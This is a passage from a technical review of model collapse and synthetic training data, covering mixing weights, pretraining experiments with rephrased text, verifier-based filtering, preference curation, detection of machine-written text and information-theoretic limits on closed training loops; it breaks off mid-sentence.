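Here $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the real distribution and the best model of the chosen type. $L$ limits how much the curvature of the log-likelihood can vary between data points, and $\alpha$ measures how firmly the data determine the parameters. The first model must also be close to the best one. Even if the chosen type of model can match the real distribution exactly ($\varepsilon=0$), the condition holds only if less than a third of the mixture is synthetic.

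The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For a simple average with unlimited samples, the next estimate is $(\mu+\lambda m)/(1+\lambda)$, where $\mu$ is the true mean and $m$ the current estimate. Each round multiplies the error by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so it shrinks for any finite $\lambda$. Bertrand and colleagues also found that a diffusion model retrained on equal amounts of real and synthetic faces, a mixture well outside their condition, kept about the same image quality as one retrained only on real faces.

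Stability doesn't mean that synthetic data improve the model. For that, they need to contain information that the real data lack. Let $V$ be the error of a model trained on the available real data, and $c^2$ the error of one trained on plentiful synthetic data. If the two errors are independent, a weight $a$ on the synthetic data gives

$$(1-a)^2V+a^2c^2,$$

which is smallest at $a=V/(V+c^2)$. If both errors are 0.01, equal weights halve the error to 0.005. With 100 times as much real data, $V$ falls to 0.0001, the best synthetic weight is about 1%, and the gain is only 1%.

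*Strong Model Collapse* also concludes that the best synthetic weight goes to zero as real data increase and that any fixed weight leaves a floor on the error. Its formula for this floor has an extra factor of $p^2$, which can't be right, because setting $a=p$ should give the floor of $p^2c^2$ for unweighted data. The mistake doesn't affect the conclusion. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) builds on the finding of a floor and describes how synthetic data may also help a model by reducing its bias, the systematic part of its error.

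The two errors aren't independent if the generator learned from the same real data. He, Xu and Cheng (2025) note in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* that synthetic samples all derived from one fixed batch of real data can't contain more information than that batch. They study a training loop that receives new real data every round but can't keep old data, for example because users have a legal right to have it deleted. Synthetic data is then useful because it retains information from earlier batches.

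We can derive their best weight from a simple average. Each round brings one batch of real data, with error $V$, and an equal amount of output from the previous model. If real data get weight $w$, the long-run error $S$ satisfies

$$S=w^2V+(1-w)^2(S+V).$$

The error is smallest, at $0.618V$, when $w=(\sqrt5-1)/2\approx0.618$, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. With $m$ times as much synthetic data as real data, the final $V$ becomes $V/m$, which gives the following results.

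| Synthetic examples per real example | Best weight on real data | Error with best weight | Error without weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.62 $V$ | 0.67 $V$ |
| 10 | 27% | 0.27 $V$ | 0.52 $V$ |
| 100 | 10% | 0.10 $V$ | 0.50 $V$ |

In all three cases, each real example should count for more than each synthetic one, even where real data get only a tenth of the total weight. He et al. prove that unweighted mixing is always worse than the best weighting and can be arbitrarily inefficient when synthetic data dominate. They also find that the same formula gives the best weight in a broad class of regression models. For regressions with more parameters than data points, *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) finds that real labels should get at least half the weight in the settings it covers.

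Using any of these weights requires telling real data from synthetic data. He and colleagues suggest watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that a generator leaves in its output, or detectors based on how probable a text is. Neither can identify every synthetic text on the web.

### Rephrased pages and generated textbooks

Language models get most of their general knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses a very large body of text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, tested synthetic data at this stage in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Their real data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and was not filtered for quality.

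A 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral produced two kinds of synthetic text. It rephrased web pages, either in clear, encyclopedia-like English or as questions and answers. It also wrote textbook chapters from keywords and outlines that the researchers took from the web. Rephrasing keeps the content of the original page, but the model has to supply nearly all the content of a textbook chapter.

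| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | no faster, and probably worse for larger models |
| One-third rephrased, two-thirds web | same loss with 5 to 10 times less training at larger data budgets |
| Textbooks only | notably higher loss |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web | higher loss |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web | lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |

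Kang and colleagues conclude that rephrased text shows no sign of collapse, while synthetic textbooks fit the predictions of the collapse literature. However, the mixture with one-third textbooks eventually beat web text, which complicates that contrast. Kang and colleagues also extrapolate the loss that each mixture would reach with unlimited data and model size. Nearly all the synthetic datasets and mixtures had a lower projected loss than web text alone, which they take as evidence against the claim that any synthetic data must eventually hurt performance.

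Their comparison doesn't contradict the theorem, however. *Strong Model Collapse* compares synthetic data with real data from the same distribution as the test. Kang and colleagues trained on unfiltered web pages but tested on Wikipedia and a collection of curated sources, so the real training data were also mismatched. If the web text and the synthetic text have unrelated mismatches $c_W^2$ and $c_S^2$, the floor for a regression trained on both is

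$$(1-p)^2c_W^2+p^2c_S^2.$$

When the mismatches are equal, a half-and-half mixture has half the floor of either source alone. Language models aren't linear regressions, but the formula explains why a mixture can do better than either source without violating the theorem. Word frequencies alone don't determine the mismatch that matters. Kang and colleagues found that the web text was closest to the test data in word frequencies but didn't produce the best models.

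They recommend about 30% rephrased text. In a finer search, this share was consistently best for encyclopedia-like text, while the best share of question-and-answer text fell from about 50% to 30% as models and datasets grew. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in small experiments. The finer search tested no other share between 20% and 50%, so the 30% figure is approximate.

A more capable generator didn't always help. Text rephrased by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was better for training than text from a 3-billion-parameter version. The 70-billion-parameter version gave no further gain, and its encyclopedia-like text was consistently worse.

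Other researchers also get the best results from mixtures. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that for every prompt tested, adding original web text to synthetic text worked better than using synthetic text alone. Most of the gain was in everyday language understanding, such as working out what a pronoun refers to or how a scene is likely to continue. Rephrased low-quality pages also gave competitive results, as long as the rest of the mixture was good.

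The best share of synthetic text may depend on what it replaces. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the best share rose from about 12.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model to about 25% for a 6-billion-parameter one, whereas Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated less synthetic text. In the 2026 study, synthetic documents replaced further repetitions of the same real documents, and each repetition is less useful than the last. This may explain part of the difference, but two model sizes aren't enough to establish a trend.

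All these pretraining experiments cover a single round, so they measure the effect of adding one generator's output to the training data. Errors that build up over successive generations could still change the best mixture.

### Mixing during fine-tuning

In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) cover a wider range of model sizes, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They fine-tuned existing Pythia models, a public series trained on identical data, rather than pretraining new ones. The fine-tuning covered five tasks, with unfiltered model output making up 0 to 50% of the examples. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 24.1% without synthetic data to 22.8% with a 20% share and 14.2% with a 50% share. Reading comprehension, where the passage provided contains the answer, fell less steeply, from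 a score of 68.2 to 60.3.

The loss of accuracy in mathematics grew roughly with the square of the synthetic share. Losses would therefore start small and rise smoothly, so the 20% that Du and colleagues describe as a safe limit may not be a real threshold. They also conclude that larger models tolerate more synthetic data. With a 30% share, the smallest model lost 38% of its accuracy in mathematics and the largest lost 16%.

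These figures may be unreliable because the paper contradicts itself. After one round with 30% synthetic data, the 6.9-billion-parameter model's accuracy in mathematics is 19.3% in three tables and 23.8% in another. The paper's formula puts the safe share of synthetic data for the largest model at about 16%, but the text gives 27%. The experiment also seems to replace real examples with synthetic ones. Without a run on a smaller, purely real dataset, we can't tell how much of the harm comes from adding synthetic examples and how much from losing real ones.

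### Synthetic text in developers' training data

Developers have used large amounts of synthetic text in pretraining since at least 2023, when Microsoft's Phi-1.5 learned mainly from generated textbooks. *It's All Training* (2026), from the AI company Pleias, says later Phi models brought back selected web text. It attributes the early recipe's weakness to repetitive wording from a single textbook template. According to Kang and colleagues, Microsoft's Phi-4 report credits synthetic data with improving reasoning but acknowledges weaker factual grounding and a greater risk of invented facts.

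Rephrasing is now common. *It's All Training* lists MiniMax, the Kimi team and NVIDIA among the developers whose recent models rely on some form of it. Leading companies also add model-written reasoning to their pretraining data, and Meta trained Llama 4 on synthetic reasoning data in a separate stage after pretraining. Leading companies don't publish their internal datasets, so outsiders can't measure the synthetic share or compare it with the shares that worked best in experiments.

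Pleias published SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens that contains no ordinary web text. Models generated all of it from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, plus some cookery pages and other documents. For each example, two specially trained models turn a passage from a real article into a question and an answer with reasoning. When the researchers prompted one large model with varying instructions instead, the questions became too similar, so they randomly set the type of question, its difficulty, the language and other features for each request.

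A 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests, and 11 to 14 points higher on tests with open-ended answers, than two models trained on real text with the same amount of computing. One of those two models learned from Wikipedia and the other from educational PDFs, and both received extra training in answering questions.

Purely synthetic training can thus produce a competitive small model, but SYNTH depended on outside sources, with Wikipedia supplying the facts and a leading language model supplying examples of reasoning. The dataset also contained questions and answers from the start, which probably helped with the tests. The SYNTH models did substantially worse than Qwen3-0.6B, a leading model of similar size, on tests where broad knowledge of the web helps. *It's All Training* attributes this to the limited set of source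 articles. Generated text can present a source in many ways but doesn't add topics the source omits.

Developers also collect synthetic text unintentionally. In early 2024, *A Tale of Tails* cited Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that ChatGPT produced about 0.1% as many words each day as people did. By August 2026, about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, according to the web estimate described at the start. The two figures measure different things, so they don't give a rate of growth.

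If a quarter of a training set were synthetic, the error floor for linear regression would be one-sixteenth of the error with entirely synthetic data. But a quarter of pages isn't necessarily a quarter of tokens, and the overall estimate doesn't identify which pages a model wrote. Developers' selection of data can also raise or lower the synthetic share. For example, a quality filter may raise it by keeping polished model output and removing clumsy human writing.

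### Rising scores and rare cases

Language models have kept improving on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge while synthetic text has spread. This is good evidence against general collapse, which would make newer models worse at most tasks. But newer models also benefit from more computing and better training methods, so synthetic data could have slowed their improvement without stopping it.

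The scores are much weaker evidence about the tail. On a test with 10,000 questions, ten of them about rare cases, a model that used to answer all ten correctly and now fails them all loses 0.1 percentage points. At an accuracy of about 90%, the random error of the score is about 0.3 points, so the loss would be too small to detect. A small improvement on common questions would more than offset it.

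Kang and colleagues found this kind of gap in their pretraining data. Some tokens that were frequent in the test texts, including Danish and Turkish words, were rare or absent in some training sets, and the models had higher losses on them. No single source, not even the web text, covered everything. The synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than the web text, but mixtures containing it still had a lower average loss.

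Schaeffer and colleagues point out that different failures matter to different people. A search company would suffer most from a model that learned invented facts, while losing the rare cases in the tail of the data could particularly harm historically disadvantaged groups. To detect that loss, researchers would have to score those cases separately and compare models trained with and without synthetic text, using the same real data and amount of computing.

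## How filtering changes the loop

Developers usually train on only some of what a model generates. They generate candidates, score them, retrain on the ones they keep, and repeat. The scorer, called a verifier, may be a program that runs generated code, a person choosing between two pictures, or another model. Models can improve from round to round, even if developers discard all the real data, because the verifier adds information from outside the loop. Filtering also passes the verifier's mistakes and preferences on to every later model.

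### What selection does to a distribution

Suppose a generator produces output $x$ with probability $p(x)$ and the verifier keeps it with probability $r(x)$. The kept data then follow the distribution

$$p'(x)=\frac{p(x)\,r(x)}{\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)}.$$

The sum in the denominator is the share of all candidates that the verifier keeps. If $r$ is the same for every output, it cancels out and the distribution doesn't change. Selection therefore helps only if the verifier can tell outputs apart in a way that the generator's probabilities don't already reflect. A model can also score its own answers, for example by majority vote, but this adds no outside information.

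A generator might answer correctly 30% of the time, with a verifier that passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Of 100 candidates, the verifier passes 27 right answers and 7 wrong ones, so 79% of the kept answers are right. If the next model reproduces the kept data exactly, a second round raises accuracy to 97%, because each round multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by nine. To keep 1,000 answers, the developer has to generate about 2,900 in the first round and 1,400 in the second.

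Now suppose 10% of the original outputs are errors that the verifier accepts as often as correct answers, such as a program that passes all the tests but fails on an input they don't cover.

| | Right answers | Errors the verifier can't detect | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| After one round | 64% | 21% | 14% |
| After two rounds | 74% | 25% | 2% |
| In the long run | 75% | 25% | 0% |

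The undetected errors multiply at the same rate as the right answers, so the ratio between them never changes. After $t$ rounds, the distribution is proportional to $p(x)\,r(x)^t$, where $p(x)$ is the original distribution and $r(x)$ is the pass rate, so eventually only the outputs with the highest pass rate remain. Further rounds can't raise accuracy above 75%, however many candidates the developer generates.

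In the formula, an output with a probability of zero stays at zero, so filtering with a verifier can only raise the probability of answers that the generator sometimes produces.

### How good a verifier has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when an imperfect verifier is good enough for a simple classifier. Each example belongs to one of two classes, a share $p$ of the synthetic labels is wrong, and the verifier keeps correct labels with probability $\phi$ and wrong ones with probability $\psi$. Most of the kept labels are correct if $(1-p)\phi>p\psi$, or

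$$p<p_*=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

With unlimited data, the retrained classifier matches the best possible one whenever the error rate $p$ is below $p_*$. Above $p_*$, it learns the opposite of every correct label. Without a verifier, $p_*$ is one half. With the verifier in our example, it is 0.9, so a generator that is wrong 70% of the time would be good enough. A single round would then give perfect accuracy instead of 79%, because the classifier learns the rule most labels follow and doesn't reproduce the remaining errors.

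This result depends on the errors being scattered. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that it treats synthetic data as correct labels with random noise, whereas a real generator's errors depend on the question. If a model consistently gets one kind of question wrong and the verifier accepts its answers, most of the labels for those questions will be wrong.

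Feng and colleagues also tested verification on a mathematical task. They trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to find the eigenvalues of five-by-five symmetric matrices. Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. The model's answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When the researchers had it produce 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that accurate in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate in only 19.2%.

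They then trained new models on up to 10 million of the generator's answers, with verifiers of different quality. Without verification, even 10 million examples, 50 times the generator's training set, left the new model worse than the generator. A perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. The break-even point was a $p_*$ of about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that keeps every right answer and about 54% of wrong ones. Feng and colleagues describe 0.65 as close to the generator's error rate, as the theory predicts, but an accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate of about 80%. The theorem therefore seems to be only a rough guide for this task.

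The results also differ from the idealized loop, in which each model reproduces the data that passes the filter. With a perfect verifier, every training answer was right to within 1%, but the new model was right less than half the time. One likely reason is that the generator's correct answers came mostly from matrices that were easy for it.

In their second experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on one-eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with human summaries. The model then summarized all the articles, and the researchers trained new models on a selection of these summaries. One verifier kept the eighth that shared the most words with the human summaries, measured by a score called ROUGE-1. Training on that eighth gave a better model than training on all 307,000 human summaries. However, the test used the same score as the selection, and the verifier needed a human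 summary of every article. The experiment therefore doesn't show that developers can do without human data, though it does show how much information selection can transfer.

A stronger model was a poor verifier. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3, which wrote better summaries than the generator, Llama-2, and kept the generated summaries to which it gave the lowest perplexity. This worked no better than choosing at random, but selecting by Llama-2's own perplexity produced a model better than the generator. They suggest that Llama-2's perplexity picks out examples that are easy to learn from, and that Llama-3's scores are less closely related to the quality of Llama-2's text. The new model was also trained on articles that the generator hadn't trained on, so some information came from outside even without an external verifier. A verifier's skill at a task is an unreliable guide to how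 well it selects. Feng and colleagues recommend estimating $p_*$ before training, which requires a sample of known correct answers.

Developers may not need many good examples either. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin et al., 2025) describes a training procedure that converges to an optimal language model even if almost all the non-synthetic data is poor. The analysis draws on boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one by concentrating on the examples that earlier classifiers got wrong. Yi and colleagues point out that the analysis assumes a strong, reliable measure of quality.

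With our simple verifier, even weak data can be enough. If only 1% of the answers are right at first, the share rises to 8%, 45%, 88% and 99% over four rounds. Starting with few right answers only delays the improvement, but undetected errors would limit how far it goes. Amin et al. found in experiments that focusing labelling on the hardest examples improved performance. Outside answers are most valuable for questions the model never answers correctly, because repeated filtering alone can't help with those.

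### Convergence to the verifier's bias

The undetected errors in the worked example stay in the data for good. Yi and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression, where the verifier's error is a matter of degree. Their verifier has its own estimate $\theta_c$ of the true parameters $\theta^*$ and accepts a data point if it is reasonably close to what $\theta_c$ predicts. It answers only yes or no. Each new model trains on accepted synthetic data alone, and its parameters $\theta_k$ satisfy

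$$\mathbb{E}\|\theta_k-\theta_c\|^2\le\rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\|\theta_0-\theta_c\|^2+d\sigma^2\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\rho^{2(k-j)-1}}{n_j}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance and $n_j$ the number of accepted examples per direction in round $j$. The constant $\rho$ is below one, so the influence of the first model shrinks toward zero. If the sample sizes keep growing, the random error also shrinks toward zero, and the loop converges to the verifier's estimate $\theta_c$. A stricter verifier makes the loop converge faster, but to the same estimate.

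A model that estimates a single average makes the trade-off easier to see. In each round, filtering discards values far from the verifier's estimate, so the new average lies between the old one and the verifier's. Let the remaining gap be 70% of the previous one each time ($\rho=0.7$), and let the synthetic samples be large enough for random error to be negligible. If the verifier's estimate is off by $\Delta$ and the first model averaged $n$ real measurements, the expected squared error after $k$ rounds is

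$$\rho^{2k}\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+(1-\rho^k)^2\Delta^2.$$

The first term is the random error from the original sample, which shrinks, and the second is the effect of the verifier's bias, which grows. The next table gives the error relative to the first model's, for 100 real measurements with a standard deviation of one.

| Verifier's bias $\Delta$ | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | In the long run |
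|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.03 | under 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 17 | 24 | 25 |

With a bias of 0.2, the first round improves the model and later rounds make it much worse, so one successful round doesn't justify running more. In the long run, the loop produces a better model than the first one only if $\Delta^2<\sigma^2/n$. When $\sigma=1$, a verifier with a bias of 0.1 therefore helps only if the developer has fewer than 100 real measurements. A developer with 1,000 would do better to train on those and not run the loop.

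Keeping the real data reduces the long-run bias. If the original average gets half the weight in every round, the bias falls to 23% of the verifier's. With a weight of 10%, it is still 73%.

Yi and colleagues tested the prediction in simulations with eight parameters. Over 60 rounds, in which the sample grew from 100 to 5,500, a biased verifier drew the model to its own estimate, and an unbiased one kept reducing the error. They then trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits from MNIST. The verifier was a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, using up to 60,000 real images. It scored the generated images, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring 10% for each digit.

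After 40 rounds with the strongest verifier, the generator had a Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images. The filtered loop therefore gave the generator much of the benefit of training on images it had never seen. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse, and without a verifier its images degraded severely.

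The results for text were less dramatic. Yi and colleagues had SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, summarize news articles for 15 rounds, and kept the one-eighth of summaries closest to the human ones. The model's score rose for several rounds and then levelled off. Without filtering, the score fluctuated around its starting point and did not collapse. Every round used real articles, which would have limited the damage.

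Some researchers try to train the verifier to correct the loop. In *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025), Han, Liang and colleagues use labelled good samples to estimate the parameters, then train a neural network to select data that bring each new model closer to this estimate. They say the error vanishes even if the sample size stays constant, but their proof assumes that each round's random error goes to zero, which requires growing samples. With a constant sample size, the bound by Yi and colleagues levels off at a fixed error, which is still much better than the unlimited growth under Replace. Han and Liang's filter also can't correct a bias in the labelled samples, because its target is estimated from them.

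### Choosing what people prefer

When someone picks the better of two pictures, the other usually isn't wrong, only less appealing. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each new model is trained on outputs chosen this way. According to Yi and colleagues' summary, the loop converges to the outputs with the highest reward, a measure of how much people like them. The average reward reaches its maximum, but diversity collapses. The analysis uses whole distributions rather than finite samples, so larger datasets wouldn't prevent the loss of diversity.

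Even a mild preference is enough. Imagine that a model produces two kinds of picture equally often and people choose between random pairs. When the two kinds compete, people choose the first 60% of the time. If the first kind has a share $a$ of the output, its share of the chosen pictures is

$$a'=a^2+2a(1-a)\times0.6=1.2a-0.2a^2.$$

The first kind's share rises from 50% to 55% in one round, to 89% after ten and to nearly 99% after 20. The loop nearly eliminates the second kind even though 40% of the choices favoured it. A model that reflected what people wanted would still produce it often.

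Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, observed this shift with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They set the reward to favour aeroplanes most, and the retrained models produced more and more of them. They also let an attacker manipulate some of the choices. Adding real images moved the output back towards the real distribution, but a limited number of them was not enough to defend against the attack.

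### How selection thins the tail

A verifier that checks correctness can also reduce variety, for instance when easy questions yield more right answers than hard ones. Suppose half of all questions are easy, with 55% of answers right, and half are hard, with 5% right. Average accuracy is again 30%. A perfect verifier keeps only the right answers, but only 8% of those are for hard questions. If the next model trains on this set, it gets little practice on the hard questions, where it most needs to improve. Developers can counter this by keeping the same number of answers for each question, where they have enough right ones. Similarly, Yi and colleagues kept a fixed share of each digit so that digits that were easy to generate would not dominate.

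Small differences in pass rates also add up over repeated rounds. Suppose 5% of correct answers are of an unusual kind that the verifier passes 80% of the time, compared with 90% for the rest. The unusual kind makes up 1.6% of correct answers after ten rounds and about 0.01% after 50. If a tenth of every training set is real data with the original 5%, the unusual kind's share settles at about 2.5%, half the original, instead of falling toward zero.

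A verifier that accepts everything above a fixed standard eventually stops narrowing the data, because once all the candidates pass, selection changes nothing. A rule that always keeps the best quarter continues to discard candidates even when all of them are good. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) analyse this kind of rule for bell curves, with a verifier that keeps a fixed share of the candidates closest to a target in each round while the data accumulate. They prove that the mean moves to the target and the variance still goes to zero, shrinking about as fast as $t^{-\psi}$ over $t$ rounds, where a larger $\psi$ means stronger narrowing.

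In one dimension, keeping the quarter of samples closest to the centre leaves only about 3% of the model's variance in each new batch. Under Accumulate, the variance of the whole dataset falls to about 10% of its original value after ten rounds and 1% after 100. By comparison, the 10% sampling bias in the earlier example left 66% after 100 rounds. Accumulation without the filter would have kept most of the variance, so the filter meant to prevent collapse is the cause of it here.

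The proof assumes a single target and a bell-shaped distribution, but Qiao and colleagues found related problems in image models. To simulate institutions such as hospitals, which can't share their data and whose own records cover only some kinds of case, they divided real images unevenly among ten parties. They used these images only as references for selecting generated ones. A diffusion model generated four times as many images as needed, and each selection method kept a quarter of them. The selected images accumulated, and each new model trained on a fixed-size subsample.

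The following table gives the results after ten rounds. The numbers are Fréchet Inception Distances, except for recall, which measures how much of the real images' variety the model covers. STL-10 is another collection of photographs in ten classes.

| How images were selected | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 recall | STL-10 | CelebA faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 106 | 0.48 | 95 | 96 |
| Closest to the centres of clusters | 102 | 0.40 | 89 | 87 |
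| Closest to the average real image | 116 | 0.35 | 111 | 87 |
| Matching the spread of real images | 115 | 0.47 | 131 | 92 |
| Shared reference, first version | 71 | 0.58 | 65 | 69 |
| Shared reference, second version | 85 | 0.57 | 69 | 75 |

On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two of the three standard methods gave worse image quality than random selection, and on CIFAR-10 all three covered less of the variety in real images. When every party had a representative sample, the same methods reduced the decline. The harm therefore came from the references, which covered too few kinds of image. Qiao and colleagues suggest that even a biased set of faces made a usable reference because faces resemble one another more than the images in the other datasets do.

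The two best methods are Qiao and colleagues' own. The parties jointly build an approximate reference distribution without sharing their original images, and selection then favours images that bring the synthetic set closer to it. The first method also gives less weight to additional images that suit a party already well covered. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that if most of the parties share a bias, the common reference will have it too.

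The selection procedure can also deteriorate if it learns from the loop. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, studied this risk in choosing variables for a model. Their data contained 4,088 measurements of gene activity for only 71 samples, so a screening step chose which measurements the model would use. When each generation's labels came from the previous model, the step's choices drifted away from the genes it would have chosen with real labels. A model later trained on real labels still did worse, because screening had already removed the useful measurements. The study concerned the selection of variables rather than training examples, but a verifier retrained on the loop's own output faces the same risk.

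### Removing machine-written text

A third kind of filter tries to keep human text and discard machine-generated text, whether or not the text is correct. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson and Lampos, 2025) proposes detecting machine-generated text in data from the web, where the share of synthetic data is unknown.

The selection formula also applies to detectors. If a quarter of a dataset is synthetic, and a detector removes 90% of the synthetic text and 5% of the real text, the synthetic share falls to 3.4%. In the regression example where a fixed mismatch sets a minimum error, this would lower that minimum by a factor of about 54. But the remaining text is no longer a random sample of either kind. The detector keeps the synthetic text that most resembles human writing and removes real text that looks machine-written. If it wrongly rejects half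 of some rare kind of human writing, that kind becomes about half as common.

At best, filtering by origin leaves the developer with only the real data. It also removes correct proofs and working programs that a model wrote, while keeping human mistakes. Filtering by correctness can produce a model better than the one that generated the data, but it requires checkable answers, which essays and stories may not have. Filtering by preference works for almost any kind of output, but it repeatedly favours some acceptable outputs over others, so it needs the most protection against loss of variety.

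When detection fails, the date of a text can still help. In a study of data of unknown origin, Amin and colleagues prove that weighting all batches equally is not always the best way to estimate an average. If the synthetic share of later batches is high enough, giving extra weight to the first batch, which is entirely real, reduces the error. If everything after the first batch is synthetic, using only the first batch avoids the 64% increase in error that builds up under equal weighting.

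## Whether a closed loop has a ceiling

A verifier can keep a loop improving because its verdicts come from outside the loop. Without outside input, a loop can't add information about the world. Synthetic data depend on the world only through the model that generated them, so they contain no more information about it than that model does. A successor trained on these data alone can't contain more either, however many rounds developers run. A well-known argument concludes that improvement must therefore stop, but a model's ability also depends on how well it can use the information it has.

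### What the data-processing inequality limits

Mutual information measures how much one quantity, $Y$, tells us about another, $W$:

$$I(W;Y)=\sum_{w,y}p(w,y)\log_2\frac{p(w,y)}{p(w)\,p(y)}.$$

The mutual information between $W$ and $Y$ is the average amount by which learning $Y$ reduces our uncertainty about $W$. We measure it in bits, and one bit is the information we get from the answer to a question with two equally likely answers.

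Let $W$ be the facts about the world, $X$ the real data, $M_1$ the first model, $Y$ its output and $M_2$ the successor. In a closed loop they form a chain,

$$W\to X\to M_1\to Y\to M_2,$$

in which each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. The data-processing inequality then gives

$$I(W;M_2)\le I(W;Y)\le I(W;M_1)\le I(W;X).$$

To prove the middle step, we can split what $M_1$ and $Y$ together tell us about $W$ in two ways:

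$$I(W;M_1)+I(W;Y\mid M_1)=I(W;Y)+I(W;M_1\mid Y).$$

Once we know the model, its output depends only on random draws that are independent of the world, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term can't be negative, so $I(W;Y)$ can't exceed $I(W;M_1)$.

Suppose the real data never mentioned an obscure painter's birthday or anything related to it. With 365 equally likely dates, the first model lacks about 8.5 bits of information. If it guesses each date equally often and writes a billion sentences about the birthday, about one in 365 will have the right date, but nothing distinguishes those sentences from the others. A successor trained on all of them will still be right one time in 365. A larger network or better reasoning wouldn't help, because nothing in the loop determines the date.

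The chain breaks if the successor has another source of information. In weak-to-strong bootstrapping, developers have usually pretrained the stronger model on a lot of real text, so the inequality limits what this model can learn from its teacher but not the total information it has. Developers also bring in outside information when they change a model's design after seeing its results on real data.

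### Working out what the data already determine

The rules of chess determine the best move in every position. By the inequality's measure, a player who knows the rules already has all the information about perfect play, but finding the best move can take an enormous amount of calculation. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules, without human games, and became stronger than any person. Standard information theory implies that it learned almost nothing, since the rules and the training procedure are both short. Finzi and colleagues attribute this result to the theory's assumption that an observer has unlimited computing power and so would know every consequence of the rules as soon as it knew the rules.

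*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses intercepted, encrypted messages to illustrate the same problem. By the standard measure, the messages contain a lot of information about an opponent's plans, even for a reader who can't decrypt them. The paper proposes counting only the information that an observer with limited computing power can use. By this measure, decrypting the messages creates information, and the data-processing inequality no longer holds.

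Finzi and colleagues go further and separate what a limited observer can learn from what looks random to that observer. They consider every program $P$ that can assign probabilities to the data $X$ within a time limit, and choose the one that minimizes

$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The length of the best program is called the epiplexity of the data, and it measures learnable structure. The second term is the number of additional bits needed to record the data using the program, and it measures apparent randomness.

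Computation can increase either apparent randomness or learnable structure. A secure random-number generator might stretch 256 random bits into a million. To anyone who can't break the generator, the output looks like nearly a million bits of randomness, but it has almost no structure to learn. Cellular automata can produce both randomness and structure. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is on or off, and a rule with only eight entries sets its next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps, given its random starting state.

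| Rule | Behaviour | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | periodic and easy to reverse | the best possible predictions almost at once, with little structure learned |
| 30 | looks random | no progress |
| 54 | complex but partly predictable | slow, steady progress, with much structure learned |

The programs that generated the three datasets were about the same length and used the same amount of computing. What a model can learn from generated data therefore depends heavily on which computation produced it.

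A model can also learn more structure than the generating program contains. Under rule 54, patterns travel along the row and collide. A network with enough computing power can apply the eight-entry rule step by step, which takes only a short program. Finzi and colleagues found that networks that had to predict the final row directly learned a longer, more complex program, probably by recognizing the patterns and how they collide.

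The order of the data also affected what the models learned. The researchers trained models on chess games written with either the moves or the final board first. Both versions contain the same information, but the board-first model had to infer which moves could have led to that board. After further training, the two models solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the board-first model was significantly better at judging who was ahead.

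A language model can calculate by writing out its reasoning. If it needs 1,000 steps to solve a problem, developers can train its successor to give the answer directly, and the successor can then use its own 1,000 steps to go further. But the steps have to be right, and if each step is correct 99% of the time, only 37% of 100-step solutions contain no errors. The automata didn't have this problem because an exact program generated the data. Finzi and colleagues also warn that data with more structure don't guarantee better results on any particular task.

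### Averaging out a teacher's errors

A student can also outperform its teacher by leaving out the teacher's random mistakes. Suppose a teacher chooses between two answers and is right 60% of the time, independently on each attempt. The majority of 25 attempts is right with probability

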